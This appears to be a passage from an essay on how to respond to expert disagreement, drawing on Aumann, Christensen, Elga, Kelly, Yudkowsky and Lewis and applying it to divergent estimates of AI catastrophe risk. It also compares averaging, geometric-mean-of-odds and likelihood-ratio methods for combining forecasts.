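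This helps the AI researchers less than it seems to. If they have common knowledge of a 20-point gap, their prior distance is at least 20 points, but nobody has measured that distance separately. They also can't find out whether they share a prior by asking what each thinks the other believes. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) shows that in finite models, as long as both people consider the same states possible, a model with a common prior can always reproduce their beliefs about beliefs up to any finite level. So a researcher who says "we just have different priors" may be right, but she can't prove it that way. She needs a way of responding to disagreement that doesn't depend on knowing whether they share a prior.

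### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have looked for a requirement that holds without Aumann's conditions by asking what a person should do when someone she considers an equally good judge disagrees with her. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) and *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) argue that she should usually move a long way toward the other person's view, a position called conciliation. A 2005 essay by Thomas Kelly, discussed in both papers, defends steadfastness, the position that she may keep her view if she judged the evidence correctly.

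In Christensen's main example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired tonight. Christensen thinks they should give the two answers roughly equal credence. The first friend can't use her answer of $43 as evidence that the second made a mistake, because that relies on the calculation in dispute. She would have independent grounds for rejecting the second friend's answer if it were $450, more than the whole bill, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic.

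The same rule stops a skeptic and a concerned researcher from dismissing each other solely because of their estimates. Elga adds that favoring oneself leads to absurd results over time. Suppose that whenever the two disagree, the concerned researcher is 70% sure that she is right and the skeptic is wrong. After a hundred disagreements, she would be almost certain that she had been right more often than the skeptic, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

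The case for conciliation doesn't require a common prior. Christensen describes two doctors who study the same patient. One assigns 65% probability to the simpler diagnosis and the other assigns 65% to the one that fits the data better, because they weigh simplicity and fit differently. AI researchers differ in a similar way over whether to expect slow change or displacement by a more intelligent species. But if the first doctor thinks her colleague's way of weighing generally leads to equally accurate diagnoses, she has no good reason to order a very painful treatment based on her own. Christensen used to think conciliation was closely tied to the idea that a body of evidence supports only one best response, but he says in an interview with 3:16 AM that he now considers the two questions largely separate.

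Kelly holds that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the concerned researcher has read it correctly, the skeptic should move to her estimate and she should keep it. He also doubts that it matters whether opponents actually exist. He compares two worlds with the same arguments about a hard problem. In one, opinion is evenly split, and in the other everyone happens to find the same side convincing. A student in the second world knows that intelligent people could have disagreed, so Kelly sees no reason for her to be more confident than a student in the first. On this view, Hinton should respond to LeCun's arguments, but the mere fact that LeCun rejects his conclusion gives him no additional reason to doubt it.

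Christensen answers that a possible opponent shows only that a mistake is possible, which everyone already knew, while an actual opponent makes it more likely that someone has made one. He imagines a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses. She should ask someone to check her work, even if she is in the unaffected 1%. This is a good answer. Kelly may be right about which of two researchers has reasoned better, but they can't use his rule to decide who should change their mind when each believes they have read the evidence correctly.

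Conciliation requires people to meet halfway only with those they consider equals. Elga defines an equal as someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set aside her views on all of them, she would have too little left to form any opinion of Beth's judgment. The dispute about AI catastrophe is similar because it is connected to disputes about whether AI systems will have goals of their own and whether engineers can fix problems in time.

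But the AI camps have more in common than Ann and Beth do. Both groups in the 2023 study expected very capable AI this century, and the camps can test each other's judgment on questions whose answers can be checked. Elga accepts that people with a good deal of common ground should give each other's views significant weight. So conciliation requires the skeptics and the concerned to move toward each other, though perhaps not all the way to the middle.

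Konigsberg (2012) argues in *The Real Problem of Disagreement* that a person must decide whether a disagreement calls for any revision using the same judgment that the disagreement has put in doubt. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time may feel so sure of today's forecast that she assumes it is one of the correct ones. She could partly avoid this by deciding how much weight to give a colleague's view before she hears it.

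Brian Weatherson points out that philosophers disagree about whether to give peers' views equal weight, so someone who conciliated about everything would have to give ground to people who reject conciliation. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that this makes conciliating about everything incoherent. He recommends giving ground on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. That exception doesn't cover AI risk, so it doesn't change his advice to the two camps.

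### What "meet in the middle" means

When two doctors are at 65% and 35%, averaging the percentages and taking the geometric mean of the odds both give 50%. For the 2023 study's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, averaging gives the 10% mentioned earlier, and the geometric mean gives the 1.7%, because √(0.0012 × 0.25) is about 0.017. This problem is easy to miss in the philosophers' examples because their numbers are symmetrical around 50%. Elga says that the equal weight view does not in general mean simple averaging.

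Averaging the two estimates makes sense for someone who thinks one of them is the correct response to the evidence but can't tell which. If she gives each a 50% chance of being correct, her own credence should be half of 20% plus half of 0.12%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes sense for someone who thinks both estimates are distorted. It gives the right answer if the skeptic's odds are too low and the concerned researcher's odds are too high by the same factor, which here would be about 14.

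A third method fits two people who started from the same prior, found separate evidence and weighed it correctly. They should multiply their likelihood ratios, which gives:

combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / prior odds

| Method | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| Average of the percentages | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% |
| Multiplied likelihood ratios, shared prior of 0.1% | 23% |
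| Multiplied likelihood ratios, shared prior of 1% | 2.9% |
| Multiplied likelihood ratios, shared prior of 10% | 0.27% |

If both started from a prior of 0.1%, the skeptic has found almost no evidence and the concerned researcher has found strong evidence of danger, so both should end above 20%. If both started from a prior of 10%, the skeptic's evidence is much stronger than the concerned researcher's.

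The first two methods also respond differently to extreme estimates. The lowest final forecast in the 2023 study was 0.0001%. Averaging it with 20% still gives 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to about 0.05%. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, however many people gave higher estimates.

Averaging also has a problem when new evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating. Suppose everyone agrees that an incident has a likelihood ratio of 10. Updating each estimate first gives 1.2% and 71%, which average 36%. Averaging first and then updating gives 53%. The 53% figure is right if the person averaging began by thinking that either side might be correct, because the incident should also change how much she trusts each side. The concerned researcher gave the incident a higher probability in advance,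 so the weight on that researcher's estimate should rise from 50% to about 73%. With the geometric mean, the order makes no difference.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky rejects the general advice to move toward people who disagree. In 2006 he called the case for it the modesty argument and objected that it treats good and bad reasoners alike. A biologist who shifts toward a creationist's view out of fairness makes her beliefs less accurate. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that the two are in the same position just because the creationist also thinks he is the reasonable one. Similarly, someone who is awake has good reason to think he is awake, even though a dreamer may not know that he is dreaming.

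Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his main rule was to try to get the issue itself right. He considered how likely the other person was to know something he didn't, but he didn't try to work out how each of them rated the other's rationality, because he had never seen a case where that would have helped. He accepted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's word about a revised analysis, but disagreed with Aumann about Orthodox Judaism without hesitation. He also wouldn't promise to stay in a room with Hanson until they agreed about the future of AI, because neither trusted the other enough.

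Yudkowsky could remember only one real use of a method inspired by Aumann. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had split a taxi fare and found an extra $20. Bostrom thought it 15% likely that the bill was his, and Yudkowsky thought it 20% likely that it was his own, so they divided the money in that proportion, with $8.57 going to Bostrom and $11.43 to Yudkowsky. Neither man had a theory to defend, and they could divide the money without deciding whose bill it was.

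Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* suggests asking whether the experts' institutions reward people for being right. An investor who spots a mispriced share can profit from it, so an outsider can seldom do better than the market price. Central bankers don't lose their own money when they get policy wrong, so Yudkowsky thought he could reasonably side with the economists who said the Bank of Japan's policy was too tight. By this test, nobody should defer much to a consensus about human extinction, since nobody can collect a reward for predicting it correctly. But the people who expect extinction have no better incentives, so the test gives Yudkowsky's side no advantage.

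In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, defended modesty, which means treating your own opinion as one among many and letting the balance of informed opinion decide what you believe. A modest biologist would barely move toward a creationist's view, because she would give weight to everyone who has studied evolution, and most of them agree with her. Modesty also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's test. To decide that an institution is failing, an outsider must rely on the judgment that the experts would question, and many people who think they have spotted such a failure are wrong. Modesty would move both Yudkowsky and LeCun toward the wide range of estimates between theirs.

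Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much on AI risk. He pointed out that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause extinction by default, and that in 2001 he had thought his own small team might build superhuman AI by about 2010. Garfinkel also counted the 2008 debate with Hanson against him. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these predictions, and a list of failures is not a fair sample of anyone's record. The list still matters to a reader who would adopt Yudkowsky's credence because it is his, though a reader who has followed his arguments can judge them directly.

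### Disputants, onlookers and policymakers

Garfinkel's advice was for onlookers, but the people in the dispute may have private evidence. Hubinger may have seen results inside Anthropic that LeCun hasn't, and LeCun may know things about how AI systems learn that he has never managed to convey. This gives each some reason to stay closer to his own estimate. But each should also expect the other to have evidence he lacks, so private evidence justifies doing so only to the extent that he has reason to think his own is stronger.

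An onlooker has no private evidence, only the experts' estimates, what she knows of their records, and as much of the argument as she can follow. Her conclusion depends heavily on how she combines the estimates. If she takes a weighted average of 0.12% and 20%, the result is below 1% only if the concerned side gets less than 4.4% of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean of the odds, she can give that side almost 40% of the weight and still be below 1%.

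An arithmetic average probably suits this dispute better than a geometric mean. The two camps seem to have different pictures of what advanced AI would do, and an onlooker who can't tell which is right should average their probabilities. The geometric mean makes more sense within a camp, where people share a picture and differ mainly in how they turn it into a number. The onlooker doesn't have to weight the camps equally, but she shouldn't weight them by headcount, because members of the same camp tend to make the same mistakes. She should also allow for the possibility that both pictures are wrong.

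A policymaker may not need a single figure. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 1%, estimates of 1.7% and 10% both justify it. If it is worth its cost only above 5%, the decision depends on how she combines the estimates, and she should be ready to defend her method.

### The credence one reports and the model one develops

Modesty could harm research if people took it as a reason to stop thinking for themselves. Elga mentions this free-rider problem, in which people skip the hard work and adopt the average of other people's opinions. If everybody did this, the average would never contain any new evidence. But Yudkowsky warns that a person who knows she is probably wrong has to give up the belief now, even if she thinks disagreeing would help her find the truth later.

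Lewis proposes keeping two credences, the one a person has by her own lights and the one she has all things considered. A concerned researcher might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% using her own model and 10% after taking the skeptics into account. She can keep developing her model, because an idea doesn't have to be probable to be worth investigating, but she should rely on the 10% when she advises a government.

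She should also say whether her figure is adjusted for other experts' views. If she publishes only her adjusted 10% and a skeptic publishes an unadjusted 0.12%, an onlooker who averages the two gets about 5%. That average gives the skeptic's view three times as much weight as hers, because her 10% already includes it. If both publish adjusted figures of 10%, the onlooker may think they reached the same conclusion independently. Hubinger called his estimate of more than 10% a personal view, which doesn't make clear whether he had already adjusted it for the views of people like LeCun. Surveys could avoid this confusion by asking each expert for both figures.
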